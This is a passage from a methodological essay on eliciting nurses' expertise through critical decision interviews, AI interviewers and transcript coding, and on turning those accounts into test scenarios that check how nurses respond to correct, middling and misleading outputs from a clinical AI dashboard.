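The interviewer goes to the timeline and asks when the nurse first felt that the man looked bad, because asking what a bad look consists of would probably produce a textbook list. The nurse had given him morphine at one o'clock and first felt it at about three, after going back to see whether the drug had worked. The interviewer asks what the nurse had expected to find. "Him asleep, or at least settled. And his heart rate down, because I'd thought it was the pain pushing it up."

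The man said the pain was much better after the morphine, but his heart rate had risen from 92 to 104. When the interviewer asked what the nurse made of that, the nurse said that pain had never been what was raising his heart rate.

The dashboard still showed "low risk", and the monitor's alarm was set to go off at 110. The nurse being interviewed says a new nurse would have seen a heart rate of 104 in a man just out of surgery, put it down to pain and moved on. The interviewer finally asks what the nurse would have done if the rate had dropped to 84 after the morphine, and the nurse answers, "Believed the screen and gone to the next patient."

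The interview has turned "I didn't like the look of him" into a cue that a test can use: a heart rate that keeps climbing after pain relief has worked. A high heart rate alone would not be enough, since many patients have one after surgery. The scenario has to include the time of the dose, the patient's report that the pain has eased, and the hourly readings, none of them high enough to set off the alarm. The last answer also supplies a companion case in which the heart rate falls and the label is right, so a nurse who calls the surgeon in both cases has not used the cue.

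### Larger samples and AI interviewers

There are several ways to use less than seventy-four hours of experts' time. One is to ask many people a few questions each. Militello has worked on adapting cognitive task analysis to studies with large samples. A short questionnaire sent to 300 nurses could show how often a dashboard misleads them, which a dozen long interviews cannot. But the people writing it wouldn't know to ask what the nurse expected to find at three o'clock. The interviewer only knew to ask that after the nurse mentioned going back.

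An AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions and talk to hundreds of people at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs large programmes of such interviews with a tool called Anthropic Interviewer. AI interviews are attractive mainly because they cost less. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, estimate that $5,000 pays for about 150 half-hour interviews by an AI model or about 30 by a professional.

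Researchers compared three ways of asking homeowners about buying windows and doors. An AI system interviewed 139 people aloud, professional interviewers spoke with 24, and another 154 recorded answers to fixed questions with no follow-up. The AI interviews went as deep as the professional ones and covered more themes, although people sounded more engaged when they spoke to a human. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, but the researchers recruited the professionals' group separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison between AI interviews and fixed questions is more reliable because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. The AI interviews produced longer, broader and deeper answers, which is good evidence that follow-up questions are worth asking.

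In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to the critical decision method because it asked people about particular events. They randomly assigned 41 university students to be interviewed by text chat, either by an AI system or by one of two trained but non-expert interviewers, about times when they had needed academic help. The AI system asked 31 questions on average, compared with 14 for the human interviewers, and collected about 65% more text. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.6 for the AI interviews and 3.8 for the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with so few students, the experiment could not rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points, which would matter a good deal to anyone looking for cues.

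Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI system skipped questions, 22 times in total, while none of the 21 interviewed by humans did. The students may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or they may have tired of its many follow-up questions. Guven and colleagues used OpenHermes 2.5, a small model far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so a current system would probably do better. They also caution that their result doesn't show whether AI could replace expert interviewers.

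Deng and colleagues cite direct comparisons of AI and human interviewers that are earlier than the one Guven and colleagues call the first. In one, sociologists gave spoken AI interviews ratings close to those they gave face-to-face interviews by trained people. In another, with only 11 interviews, the answers were of similar quality, but participants found the AI interview less interesting.

AI interviewers do well in studies that compare them with human interviewers on depth. None of these studies used the critical decision method or checked whether the interviewer recovered the cues behind an expert's judgement. Consumers and students can mostly say what they think when asked. But when a nurse says they "didn't like the look of him", the interviewer has to recognise that the phrase leaves out what the nurse noticed, and know where in the timeline to look for it.

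Complaints from people interviewed by AI suggest that this is a weak spot. Of the 66 people an AI system interviewed for *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 65% thought it kept to the topic, but 29% found its questions too generic, 29% found it insufficiently sensitive to their answers, and 27% reported limited depth. *From Chat to Interview* (2026), on finding out what users need from new software, likewise concludes that free-form AI chat tends to open with generic questions and miss unstated needs. Its remedy is to build experienced interviewers' methods into the system. Someone could do the same with the passes of the critical decision method. An easy test would be to have an AI system and a trained interviewer question different nurses about the same kind of event, then count the usable cues from each.

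Until someone does, it makes sense to have an AI system run the knowledge audit with many nurses and have people conduct the long interviews about the best cases that turn up. An AI interviewer saves the interviewer's fee but not the expert's time, and good experts are often harder to find than interviewers. An interviewer that works only from a transcript, as Deng and colleagues' system did, also misses what the expert shows without saying, such as how hard to press a fingernail to check the circulation.

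Interviewing a model in place of the expert, to save the expert's time, would be a mistake. In *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, Van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach had ChatGPT play the expert and found its interviews quicker and better structured than those with two human experts. The journal rejected the paper, and one reviewer, who had recommended a major revision, asked whether anyone had checked that ChatGPT's answers were correct. Even if a model correctly repeated what people have written about nursing, that would not help much here, because the interviews are for finding what they haven't written down.

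### AI-assisted coding of transcripts

After the interviews, analysts have to code the transcripts by marking each passage that describes a cue, a goal, a judgement and so on. On the sepsis project, at least two analysts read every incident separately, listed the cues and then met to agree on them. They found that physicians judged capillary refill (how quickly colour returns to skin after it is pressed) in several ways, and they drew up a separate inventory of the signs involved.

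An AI model can read the same transcripts in minutes, but there is little evidence about how well it analyzes interviews about work. *Comparison of human and AI-driven interview data analysis in industrial work context* describes the evidence from real industrial settings as still limited. The software engineering study warns that AI-written summaries may omit, rearrange or alter details. Plausible alterations would be the worst kind for test builders. For example, a model with extensive medical knowledge might shorten the invented nurse's story to "elevated heart rate after surgery", which is accurate but omits the cue.

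A few precautions would catch most of this. The builders can have the model quote the expert word for word for every cue it lists, and use a simple program to check that each quote is in the transcript. They can also code several transcripts by hand first and count the cues the model missed, since overall agreement could be high even if the model missed every unusual cue. A person should still read the whole transcript for any case that will become a scenario.

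### KUPAS MASTER

*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report by the KUPAS MASTER team at Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University, describes a commercial platform that automates much more of the process. The platform extracts pieces of experience from interviews and work records and packages them as rules, constraints, best practices, examples of failure, unusual cases and step-by-step skills for an AI agent to use. For a random sample of 20 users, in fields from accounting to emergency management, it produced 23,024 individual records from 1,576 files and merged them into 13,113 shared items. One of the 20, who mediates disputes over workplace injuries, supplied just two interview files, which the platform turned into 167 items.

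The team then put 177 professional questions to three versions of an AI agent. The version with no extra material scored 70.63 out of 100 on average, the version that could search the original files scored 79.75, and the version with the extracted items scored 89.58. The third version beat both others on 176 of the questions.

An AI model did the scoring, and the study had no human evaluation to check it. No worker used the agent either, so the scores can't show whether it would help or mislead one. They suggest that well-organised experience is more useful to an AI agent than a pile of documents. According to the platform's records, people had finished verifying only nine of the 818 items that had been through its automated cross-review, so it remains unclear whether the extracted items match what the practitioners know.

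Test builders can still borrow from the platform's form for recording a case. It has six parts: context, cues, judgement, action, boundaries and outcome. "Boundaries" covers the conditions under which the expert would stop or hand the case to someone else, which interviewers easily forget to ask about. The form also separates the expert's observations from their inferences, and the expert's reasons from any that a model has suggested. It doesn't treat a cue as ignored just because the expert didn't mention it. An interviewer who notices the gap can go back and ask.

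Platforms like this one also create a new risk that the assistant will be given the test's answers in advance. This happens if a hospital loads its nurses' accounts into the assistant and the builders write the test from the same accounts. The builders should set aside the cases they intend to use before anyone loads the rest into the assistant.

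## Checking whether the experts' accounts can be trusted

In the invented interview, the surgical nurse said the patient's heart rate rose from 92 to 104 after morphine had eased the pain. Before using this detail in a test, the builders need to know whether the heart rate really rose and whether the rise was what worried the nurse. They also need to know whether another analyst would have found the same cue in the transcript, and whether such a rise is a real sign of trouble or only something this nurse believes. Good evidence on one of these points may not settle the others, since a nurse could remember the case accurately and report it honestly but still be wrong about the medicine.

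Much of the direct evidence dates from the 1980s and 1990s, and much of it comes from Klein Associates, Gary Klein's own company.

### Telling the same story twice

Militello cites a 1987 study by Taynor and colleagues that found consistent retellings. This is encouraging, because a cue that appeared in only some tellings would be no use in a test. But someone who has spent two hours going through a case with an interviewer may later remember the interview as well as the event. And a study that starts with the first interview can't detect earlier changes to the story.

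Klein and MacGregor prefer incidents from the previous three months, though they say that memory for critical incidents seems quite good even after a year or more. They offer no measurements, but explain that these events are vivid, sometimes with lives at stake, and that people have since thought about and discussed them. Such discussion could just as well be a reason for caution, since a nurse who talks a case over with colleagues may pick up their explanation of it.

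People may also tell a consistent story that flatters them. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists questionable reliability among the drawbacks of Flanagan's older method. It also warns that people may be reluctant to take part if someone might scrutinise their performance.

Test builders can run a small version of the 1987 study themselves. After three months, a different interviewer could call a few of the nurses and ask them to describe the case again, without reading out the first account. Test builders should mainly compare the cues and times in the two accounts, because the nurses will probably give the same main events of a dramatic night even if the details have changed.

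### Agreement between coders

Suppose two analysts read 100 passages of transcript and decide whether each one describes a cue. Both mark 40 passages and both reject 45. The first analyst alone marks another 8, and the second alone marks another 7. They agree on 85 passages, but some of that agreement is luck. In total the first analyst marked 48 passages and the second marked 47. Two people marking at random at those rates would both mark about 23 passages (0.48 × 0.47 of the total) and both reject about 28 (0.52 × 0.53), so they would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

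$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} \approx 0.70$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

The correction matters most for rare things. If both analysts mark only 2 passages, both reject 83 and they split the other 15 as before, they still agree on 85 out of 100. But they would now agree on about 83 by chance alone, so kappa falls to 0.13. Test builders are often looking for rare passages, such as an odd remark about a patient's hands, so a high percentage of agreement should not reassure them.

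Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 passages, a kappa of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. With 24 passages in the same proportions, it would be about 0.29.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) concerns necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of the bowel in premature babies and is easy to mistake at first for an immature gut. Nineteen nurses from three hospitals described cases in critical decision interviews. The researchers divided each case wherever the nurse's view of the baby changed, which gave 117 segments, and two people independently coded a random 24 of them. Agreement between them, measured by kappa, was 0.81 for the cues, 0.82 for how concerned the nurse was, and 0.74 for whether the nurse suspected the disease, but only 0.50 for what the nurse did. One coder then coded the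 remaining segments alone.

The result for cues is good news for test builders, who mainly want cues. The result for actions is surprising because actions are the most visible part of the job, though with 24 segments some of the gap may be chance. Agreement between coders is evidence only about the coding, since both coders can correctly mark a cue that the nurse misremembered.

### What other nurses thought of the findings

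Beth Crandall and colleagues at Klein Associates checked their findings about neonatal nurses by showing them to nurses they had not interviewed. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, they planned to condense the interviews into a "Nursing Decision Profile" and have both highly experienced and novice nurses evaluate its validity and usefulness. Militello cites the independent nurses' favourable verdict and the gaps in existing training materials as evidence for the method.

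Asking independent nurses is a much better check than asking the people interviewed. Klein and MacGregor found that experts were nearly always pleased with the accuracy of the reports about them, but most people would be pleased with a careful, respectful account of their skill.

Independent reviewers can be too agreeable as well. A nurse who reads that a change in a baby's colour may be an early warning sign will probably agree, because it sounds like good nursing. The builders can check for this by mixing in a few invented cues that sound equally sensible. If reviewers accept those as readily as the cues from the interviews, their approval is little evidence that the experts' accounts are accurate.

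The gap in the training materials has more than one possible explanation too. Militello found that textbooks typically listed the signs of necrotising enterocolitis without separating early from late ones, and focused on the abdomen. The nurses also watched the baby's colour, activity and general look. One or two early gut signs made them suspicious, and in most cases they called a doctor or the nurse in charge when early gut signs appeared together with signs of infection. The textbooks may have left out real expertise, but they would also leave out any mistaken belief that the nurses had picked up from each other.

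Interviews about sick babies can't show how well a sign predicts the disease, because they leave out the babies who stayed well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 babies develop the disease, and 40 of those 50 have a swollen belly beforehand. Nurses would mention the swelling in four out of five stories, so it would look like an excellent warning sign. But if 285 of the other 950 babies also have a swollen belly at some point, only 40 of the 325 babies with swollen bellies, or 12%, have the disease. These numbers are made up, but Militello notes that all the early signs are likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay. The study did ask nurses for cases in which they had wrongly suspected the disease, as well as cases they had missed. Test builders should ask for both kinds of case too, though these still leave out the healthy babies nobody worried about.

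Militello was also surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the 5 less experienced ones, and suggested that two years in nursing might be enough to learn the strategies. That is hard to tell from a group of five. The less experienced nurses may also have been able to describe the right cues in an interview but would notice them later, or less often, on the ward. An interview can't show whether someone who knows a cue would spot it in time, which is one reason to build a test.

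### The experiment on the shorter tools

Applied cognitive task analysis has been tested in an experiment with a comparison group, which the critical decision method mostly lacks. Militello and Hutton published the experiment in 1998, and the Navy report by Militello and colleagues describes it in detail. The interviewers were 23 graduate students who knew nothing about the work they would ask about. Twelve interviewed fire commanders, and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians, who judge threats from the signals they pick up.

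All the students attended a two-hour introduction to cognitive task analysis. The researchers then matched them for age, sex and education and divided them at random into two groups. Eleven students took a six-hour workshop on the three tools, while the other 12 got no further training and ran their interviews however they thought best. Each student led one interview and watched another, then spent four hours turning the notes into a table of the job's mental demands, a set of learning objectives and changes to a training manual.

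The students who took the workshop did well on several measures. Two of the researchers, who did not know which students had taken it, classed 93% of the items in those students' tables as being about mental skills rather than facts or procedures. One expert in each field estimated that 95% of the firefighting material and 90% of the naval material was information that probably only experienced people would know.

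Accuracy was more uneven, with experts rating 92% of the firefighting learning objectives as accurate but only 54% of the naval ones. Militello and colleagues attribute the lower naval figure to the job's technical language, and say that in a number of cases the raters could tell what a student must have meant. A trainer can correct such mistakes in class, but a nurse has to answer a test question as written, so one wrong term may make the whole scenario wrong.

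The students without the workshop did about as well. Those who had taken it felt more confident about leading an interview, but Militello and colleagues were surprised to find so few differences. They point out that the groups were small and varied a lot internally. The introduction had also taught everyone to fill in the table of mental demands, and some of the students without the workshop may have used it to structure their questions. The experiment is decent evidence that beginners who know what to look for can collect relevant material, but it does little to show that the tools themselves are the reason. Militello and colleagues conclude that the results "strongly suggest" the tools are reliable and valid, but this comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion.

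The experiment left open whether two interviewers would bring back the same cues, which matters a great deal to test builders. The researchers tried to count how many items the students' tables had in common, but gave up because the raters had to guess too much about whether entries such as "look of the smoke" and "color and movement of smoke" were the same. Informally, the researchers thought that most students had not produced identical items. Each student had heard only two experts, while Militello and colleagues generally recommend three to five.

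Even the two naval experts who rated the material agreed on the importance of a manual change only 34% of the time. They had served on different types of ship and taught different courses, and the researchers used the ratings of the one with more sea experience. A test builder who did the same would be testing people on one ship's way of working.

### Other techniques, and what experts leave out

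Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues note in *Eliciting knowledge from experts* that researchers on decisions, human factors, cognitive science and expert systems have used various methods to draw out expert knowledge. Burton, Shadbolt and their colleagues directly compared some of these, including interviews, thinking aloud, and more artificial exercises such as sorting cards into groups. Thinking aloud took a lot of time for what it produced, and card sorting did better than expected for such an artificial exercise. But the researchers were counting the pieces of knowledge each method produced for expert systems. A nurse who sorts 40 symptom cards into piles may reveal how the symptoms relate to each other, but won't reveal which one mattered with a particular patient. Brown and colleagues present cognitive task analysis as a complement to other ways of studying thought, and don't claim it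 is superior.

It is also unclear how much the shorter tools miss. Militello and colleagues suspected that they bring out shallower information than the critical decision method does, but had not measured the difference.

Any of these methods probably works better than asking an expert to explain the job. Richard Clark and colleagues, working largely with surgeons, found that experts who describe a procedure from memory leave out a large share of it, often put at around 70%. They seem to omit decisions more often than physical actions. The researchers counted omissions against a list of steps pooled from structured interviews with several experts. Any step that all the experts left out would be missing from that list, so the true omission rate could be higher. The comparison also somewhat favours structured interviews, because the list came from them.

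Test builders can reduce the risk of missing something by pooling several experts' accounts of the same kind of event. If each of four nurses independently has a 50% chance of mentioning a particular cue, the chance that none of them mentions it is about 6%. But if one nurse responds to a cue automatically and so leaves it out, the others probably do too, so the chances are not independent and the real figure will be higher.

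### Why better training is only indirect evidence

Most studies of whether cognitive task analysis works have looked at training. A 2013 meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon found that trainees on courses based on these methods scored about 0.87 standard deviations higher than trainees on other courses. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee on such a course would outscore about 80% of the people on an ordinary one. Part of the advantage may come from the extra care designers take with a course after weeks of interviews.

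Even if all of it comes from the interviews, a course can still be useful with faults that would ruin a test. Students taught nine good cues and one bad one may still do much better than students who learned only five good cues. A test that used the bad cue would mark a nurse down for a correct judgement. A cue that every competent nurse already knows is also useful in a course, because the students don't know it yet, but it is almost useless for telling good nurses from better ones.

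*A Cognitively Oriented Approach to Task Analysis* (1998) combined interviews, expert ratings and thinking aloud to identify what a job requires, then used the results to write performance tests. It presents the tests as an illustration of how task analysis can contribute to valid measurement, but doesn't compare them with tests written another way.

### Whether people know why they did something

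The most serious objection to the interviews rests on a 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own judgements, and give whatever reason seems plausible. In one of their demonstrations, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all of them denied it when the researchers suggested it.

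If nurses are like the shoppers, a nurse who cites the heart rate may have reacted to the patient's skin and settled on the heart rate afterwards because it sounded more respectable. Klein and MacGregor partly concede this. They found it particularly difficult to learn which cues experts had used when they decided by recognising a situation, because those cues are less accessible to consciousness. It was easier when people had had time to deliberate. The interviews therefore work least well for fast, skilled judgements, which are the reason for doing them.

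K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the best-known reply in 1980. They argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they say it during the task or straight afterwards, and if nobody asks them to explain it. Their argument supports much of what people report when thinking aloud, but much less of what they say in an interview three months later. It also covers some of the interviewer's questions better than others. An interviewer who asks "What did you see when you went in?" is asking about something the nurse may have attended to. Asking "What made you go back to him?" avoids suggesting a cue, but it requires the nurse to name a cause, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers misidentified the causes of their choices.

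Defenders of the critical decision method also reply that it ties the expert's account to one real event. Klein and MacGregor say that building a timeline revives memories of the setting, and they cite research in which eyewitnesses testified more accurately after going over an event from more than one point of view. That is a fair argument for trusting the nurse on what happened and in what order. It doesn't show that the nurse can identify which detail changed their mind, because eyewitnesses are asked only what they saw.

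The builders can use a cue in a test without knowing whether it caused the original nurse's judgement, as long as it makes a difference to good nurses in general. They can check this by experiment. They could give the case to ten nurses who have never heard the story, and its companion, in which the heart rate falls, to ten others. If eight of the first ten would call the surgeon and only two of the others would, the cue matters to nurses' judgements, whatever the original nurse was reacting to. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 40 tries. If the two groups respond alike, the builders should go back and ask what else the original nurse could have been reacting to. The experiment works only for cues that can be conveyed in writing, and a reading is easier to notice on a page than on a busy ward.

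### Knowing how the story ended

Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an episode ended think the ending was more foreseeable than people who don't know it do. A nurse who remembers a patient collapsing at five o'clock will find it hard to remember how ordinary he looked at three o'clock. The nurse's account will then contain too many warning signs and too little doubt, and a test scenario written from it will be too easy.

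It helps to ask the nurse what they knew at each moment in the timeline, but they answer knowing about the collapse. Monitor logs are more useful. If the log shows that the heart rate was 97 at three o'clock and reached 104 only at half past four, the nurse had less evidence than the story suggests. Cases that the nurse worried about but that came to nothing are also useful, because the nurse will remember those with the opposite bias.

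### Whether the expert was right

Even when an expert describes a judgement accurately, the judgement itself may be bad. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition apply to each kind of decision separately. A surgical nurse gets quick feedback when a patient collapses on the ward, but may never hear about a patient who deteriorated two days after moving to another unit. The nurse also learns little when a patient recovers after a needless call to the surgeon, because the call may seem to have caused the recovery. Experts have had even less practice at predicting how an AI assistant will fail.

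Hoffman defines an expert as someone whom peers regard highly and whose judgements are uncommonly accurate and reliable. Where feedback is poor, a person can be highly regarded without being accurate. Several such people may agree because they learned from the same confident colleague, so agreement among experts is most valuable when they trained in different places.

### A checking procedure

For a collection of 60 incident accounts, the checks could run in this order.

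1. Return each written account to the nurse who gave it, and ask for corrections of fact. This catches the interviewer's mistakes, such as a wrong dose or a misheard time.
2. Have a second coder work through at least 12 of the transcripts, chosen at random, without seeing the first coder's marks. Calculate kappa separately for cues, judgements and actions, because a good average can hide a bad category. Where kappa is low, the coders should rewrite the definitions and try again on fresh transcripts. Both should code every account that will become a scenario.
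3. Compare the account with the patient's chart, the drug record and the monitor log. If the nurse and the log disagree about a number, use the log. If the nurse mentions something that no record would contain, such as cold hands, keep it and note that nothing confirms it. A log can establish that a reading was on the screen, but not that the nurse looked at it.
4. Look up how often the same cue appeared in similar patients who stayed well. The records will allow this for heart rates and temperatures, though rarely for the look of a patient.
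5. Give the case to several nurses from other hospitals who supplied no accounts. They should judge it first without knowing the outcome or what the original nurse did, and only then read the full account and comment on it. Reviewers who start with the ending will have the same hindsight as the nurse who told the story.

For the last step, the builders may want a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Saravanan, Jones and colleagues, in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, combined a Delphi study with critical decision interviews to develop sepsis training for nursing students. Answering separately keeps a senior nurse from swaying the others at the start. The later rounds push people towards agreement, so the builders should keep the first-round answers. If the reviewers split evenly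 at first but agree by the third round, the final consensus would hide that the case was difficult.

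## Turning accounts of real cases into test scenarios

The sepsis team at Cincinnati Children's turned its 23 incident accounts into six simulated cases, which physicians worked through on mannequins in a copy of the emergency department. The team built the cases for training, but turning accounts into a test takes much the same work. The person giving an account already knows how the case ended, so the scenario must be written without revealing the ending to the test taker.

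*Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training* (Patterson, Militello and colleagues, 2016) drew on interviews with four interns, four senior residents and six faculty physicians. The experts described more hypothesis testing and more violated expectations than the novices did. This suggests that a good scenario should let people form an expectation about the patient and then give them some reason to doubt it.

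### Listing the cues and choosing the moment

The builders first list every cue in the account, with its source and when it became available. For the invented surgical nurse's patient, the list would include the morphine, the climbing heart rate, the eased pain and the "low risk" label. They should also list facts the nurse ignored, such as a normal temperature, because the scenario needs them as background.

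An account is more useful if it includes how the expert picked up each cue. The Cincinnati team's inventory listed several ways to judge the circulation in a child's hands and feet. If a scenario gave only the time colour took to return to the skin, a physician who relies on how a child's feet feel would do worse than in real life.

Next, the builders choose the decision point, where the scenario stops and whoever is taking the test must make a judgement. At one o'clock nobody could have known that the surgical patient was getting worse, and once his heart rate passes 110 the alarm will alert everyone. To find the best moment in between, the builders can show different nurses drafts that stop at two, three and four o'clock. If hardly anyone would act at two and nearly everyone would at four, the builders should use the draft that stops at three.

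Training scenarios typically began in the acute phase of sepsis, but the Cincinnati team gave its scenarios earlier timelines and decision points. Militello explains that in several accounts the child was in early sepsis and deteriorated slowly, which made subtle cues easier to miss.

The team also built in cues and clusters of cues that came up often in the interviews. Combining accounts this way covers many cues with few scenarios and makes the patients harder to identify. But it can produce a patient with two signs that never occur together, and the builders would have no monitor log or real outcome to check the scenario against. Combining accounts also favours the cues that most experts mention. For a test, it is safer to base each scenario on one account and take only the background from others.

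### Fixing what is visible at each moment

For the surgical patient, the builders might write the record below, using the monitor log to fill the gaps in the nurse's account.

| Time | Observation chart | Nursing notes | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Heart rate 92, temperature 37.4 °C | Severe pain, morphine given | Low risk |
| 2:00 | Heart rate 98, temperature 37.5 °C | No entry | Low risk |
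| 3:00 | Heart rate 104, temperature 37.5 °C | Says pain is much better | Low risk |

The scenario leaves out everything that happened after three o'clock, including the call to the surgeon. It lists heart rate and pain in separate columns because a sentence like "his heart rate has risen although his pain has eased" would make the connection for the nurse. It also includes the charts of the seven other patients.

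A written scenario can also point out cues that the person being tested should have to notice. A nurse who reads that a patient "looks grey" doesn't have to see it. The Cincinnati team used videos and screenshots to show changes in the skin, so physicians had to interpret what they saw. The team also wrapped the mannequins' hands and feet in ice before each session to make them cold, and used a voice modulator so that an instructor could speak through the mannequin as an infant, a toddler or an older child.

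Research on situational judgement tests gives some support for showing a case rather than describing it in writing. Employers use these tests to select staff. Candidates are given a situation at work and choose or rate possible responses. *Situational judgment tests* (Whetzel and McDaniel, 2009) describes a comparison of video and written versions of the same material in a high-stakes exam. Scores on the video version correlated 0.34 with later measures of interpersonal performance, and scores on the written version only 0.08. That result concerns reading people's behaviour, but it may also apply to judging a patient's condition by sight.

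Some of the standard advice for these tests needs adapting. Sullivan, Whetzel and McCloy (2019), in *Literature Summary*, a report for the US Air Force, recommend keeping most scenarios to about 100 words, partly because long ones may test reading and working memory. A description of eight patients will not fit into 100 words, and keeping track of them is part of a night nurse's job. The builders can at least limit the extra reading by presenting the information on the charts that nurses use every night.

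Sullivan and colleagues also warn against scenarios in which the best answer is to get more information, because that answer is too obviously sensible. On a ward, though, the right decision is often to get more information by going to look at the patient. The builders could make this a harder choice by letting the nurse visit only one patient in the next 15 minutes, so that choosing the man with the bowel operation means leaving someone else waiting.

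Before finalizing the record, the builders should try the draft on an expert, as in a simulation interview. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* describes Cannon-Bowers and colleagues' five-step guide to designing simulations, in which experts think aloud and then answer more focused questions.

### Keeping the wrong reading tempting

A nurse could easily attribute the surgical patient's heart rate to pain. Someone editing the scenario knows this is wrong, so they may see the entry about severe pain as clutter. If they cut it, the heart rate no longer has an innocent explanation and the scenario becomes much easier.

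One of the Cincinnati scenarios centred on a mistake of this kind. It looked at first like a straightforward case of hypovolaemia, a shortage of fluid in the circulation, until further information pointed to sepsis. Militello calls this a "garden path" scenario. It is fair only if the early information is true and consistent with the wrong diagnosis. A false laboratory result would instead test whether people can detect laboratory errors.

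People taking a test also look for patterns in the answers. A nurse who realises that the test is about deteriorating patients could do well by always calling the surgeon, so the builders need cases where the obvious answer is wrong. The sixth Cincinnati scenario involved a child with supraventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rhythm that a physician could easily mistake for sepsis. When the team tried out its scenarios, each physician faced three cases of sepsis and one of something else, so a physician who diagnosed sepsis every time would still have been right in 75% of the cases.

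About half the patients in the dashboard test could reasonably be stable. These can include the companion case from the interview, in which the heart rate falls, and cases that worried a nurse but turned out not to be serious.

### Removing identifying detail

A patient's family or the nurse's colleagues may recognise the events even with the names removed. US health privacy rules provide a useful checklist of 18 kinds of identifier to remove, including exact dates, but a rare operation on a small ward could still identify the patient.

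The builders should shift all the times by the same amount, which preserves the intervals, and change details that don't affect the judgement, such as the patient's occupation. Changing the patient's age can affect the judgement in ways the builders may not notice. Many older people take drugs that slow the heart, so a rate of 104 may be more worrying in a man of 80 than in a man of 40. A clinician should therefore approve each change, and the builders should store a list of the changes separately from the test. If a case is still recognisable, they should get permission to use it or leave it out. Nurses shouldn't take a scenario based on a case from their own ward, since they may remember how it ended.

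### Adding the assistant's output

So far the scenario has only a label from the dashboard. Suppose a new version adds a sentence of explanation. At three o'clock, it could show any of these:

- **Good:** "Heart rate up by 12 in two hours despite pain relief. Reassess the patient now."
- **Middling:** "Heart rate 104, below the alarm limit. Continue routine observations and review any changes."
- **Misleading:** "Low risk. Heart rate is consistent with pain after surgery. No action needed."

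The builders should grade output by the information available when the assistant produced it, rather than by how the case ended. "Low risk" was a fair label at one o'clock, even though the patient later got worse. By three it was misleading, because the chart and the notes together gave reason to doubt it.

The test should include the middling version, even though comparing only good and misleading output would be clearer. An assistant may produce a lot of output that is true but not much help, and a nurse who reads it may feel that someone has already checked the patient. All three versions should be alike in length, layout and tone. Otherwise nurses may learn to spot misleading output by its style, which they couldn't do on the ward.

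If the dashboard misleads nurses about half the patients in the test, they will soon stop trusting it, and their later answers will reveal little about how they would respond to a dashboard that is usually right. The builders can avoid this by adding plenty of ordinary patients for whom the output is correct.

### Real errors and planted errors

The misleading sentence about pain could be something the assistant really produced, or the builders could have written it themselves.

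To get real output, the builders run the assistant on the scenario's data. If they changed the case, they need to use the changed version, because even a small change may affect the output. An assistant that writes text may give different answers to the same chart, so they should run it many times. Suppose 50 runs produce 38 good summaries, 9 middling ones and 3 misleading ones. If nurses given a misleading summary make a mistake 40% of the time, the assistant would lead a nurse into a mistake in about 2.4% of cases like this one (3 in 50, multiplied by 0.4). The builders couldn't estimate this from planted errors alone, because they decide how often those occur.

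The most dangerous real errors may be rare. If 5 in every 1,000 of the dashboard's labels are false reassurances, as supposed earlier, the builders would have to check about 4,000 labels to find 20, and most of those 20 might concern the same kind of patient. The builders can instead plant an error whenever they need one, adding it to a case while keeping everything else the same. They can also plant errors that the assistant hasn't made yet but plausibly could.

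Planted errors have a different weakness, which is that they tend to be too easy to catch. A real algorithm that misses slow changes will make errors on patients whose signs appear slowly, and nurses probably find those patients difficult too. If the test builders put "low risk" on a randomly chosen patient who is obviously ill, nearly every nurse will reject it. The results would then make nurses seem much safer with the dashboard than they are.

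A pilot study that Militello led had a similar problem. It tested an app for training people to troubleshoot tourniquets. In one test, learners examined mannequins with tourniquets already in place and corrected any errors they found. There were only two tourniquets, so each learner provided very little data. The error was also so obvious that nearly everyone corrected it, whether or not they had used the app, so the test couldn't show whether the app had taught them anything. The mannequins didn't bleed either, which removed some key cues. Other measures worked better, including flashcards on which people had to tell incorrect applications from correct ones. Militello reports that these could distinguish novices from skilled performers.

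It makes sense for the builders to use real errors wherever they can find enough, and to model planted errors on documented ones. Answers to the interview questions about misleading machines will supply some of these. Each planted error should go in a case about the kind of patient with whom the real error tends to occur, so a missed trend belongs with a patient who is deteriorating slowly. As a check, the builders could mix 20 real outputs with 20 planted ones and ask a few nurses to tell them apart. If the nurses do much better than chance, the planted ones need rewriting. The builders should also report results for real and planted errors separately, since only the real ones show what this assistant does.

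### How the sepsis scenarios performed

If a scenario requires expertise, experts should do better on it than novices. In *A validation argument for a simulation based training course*, Geis and colleagues (2018) tested the five Cincinnati sepsis scenarios on 18 physicians, six each at novice, intermediate and expert level. Each physician completed three scenarios, and physicians recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54 simulations (35%).

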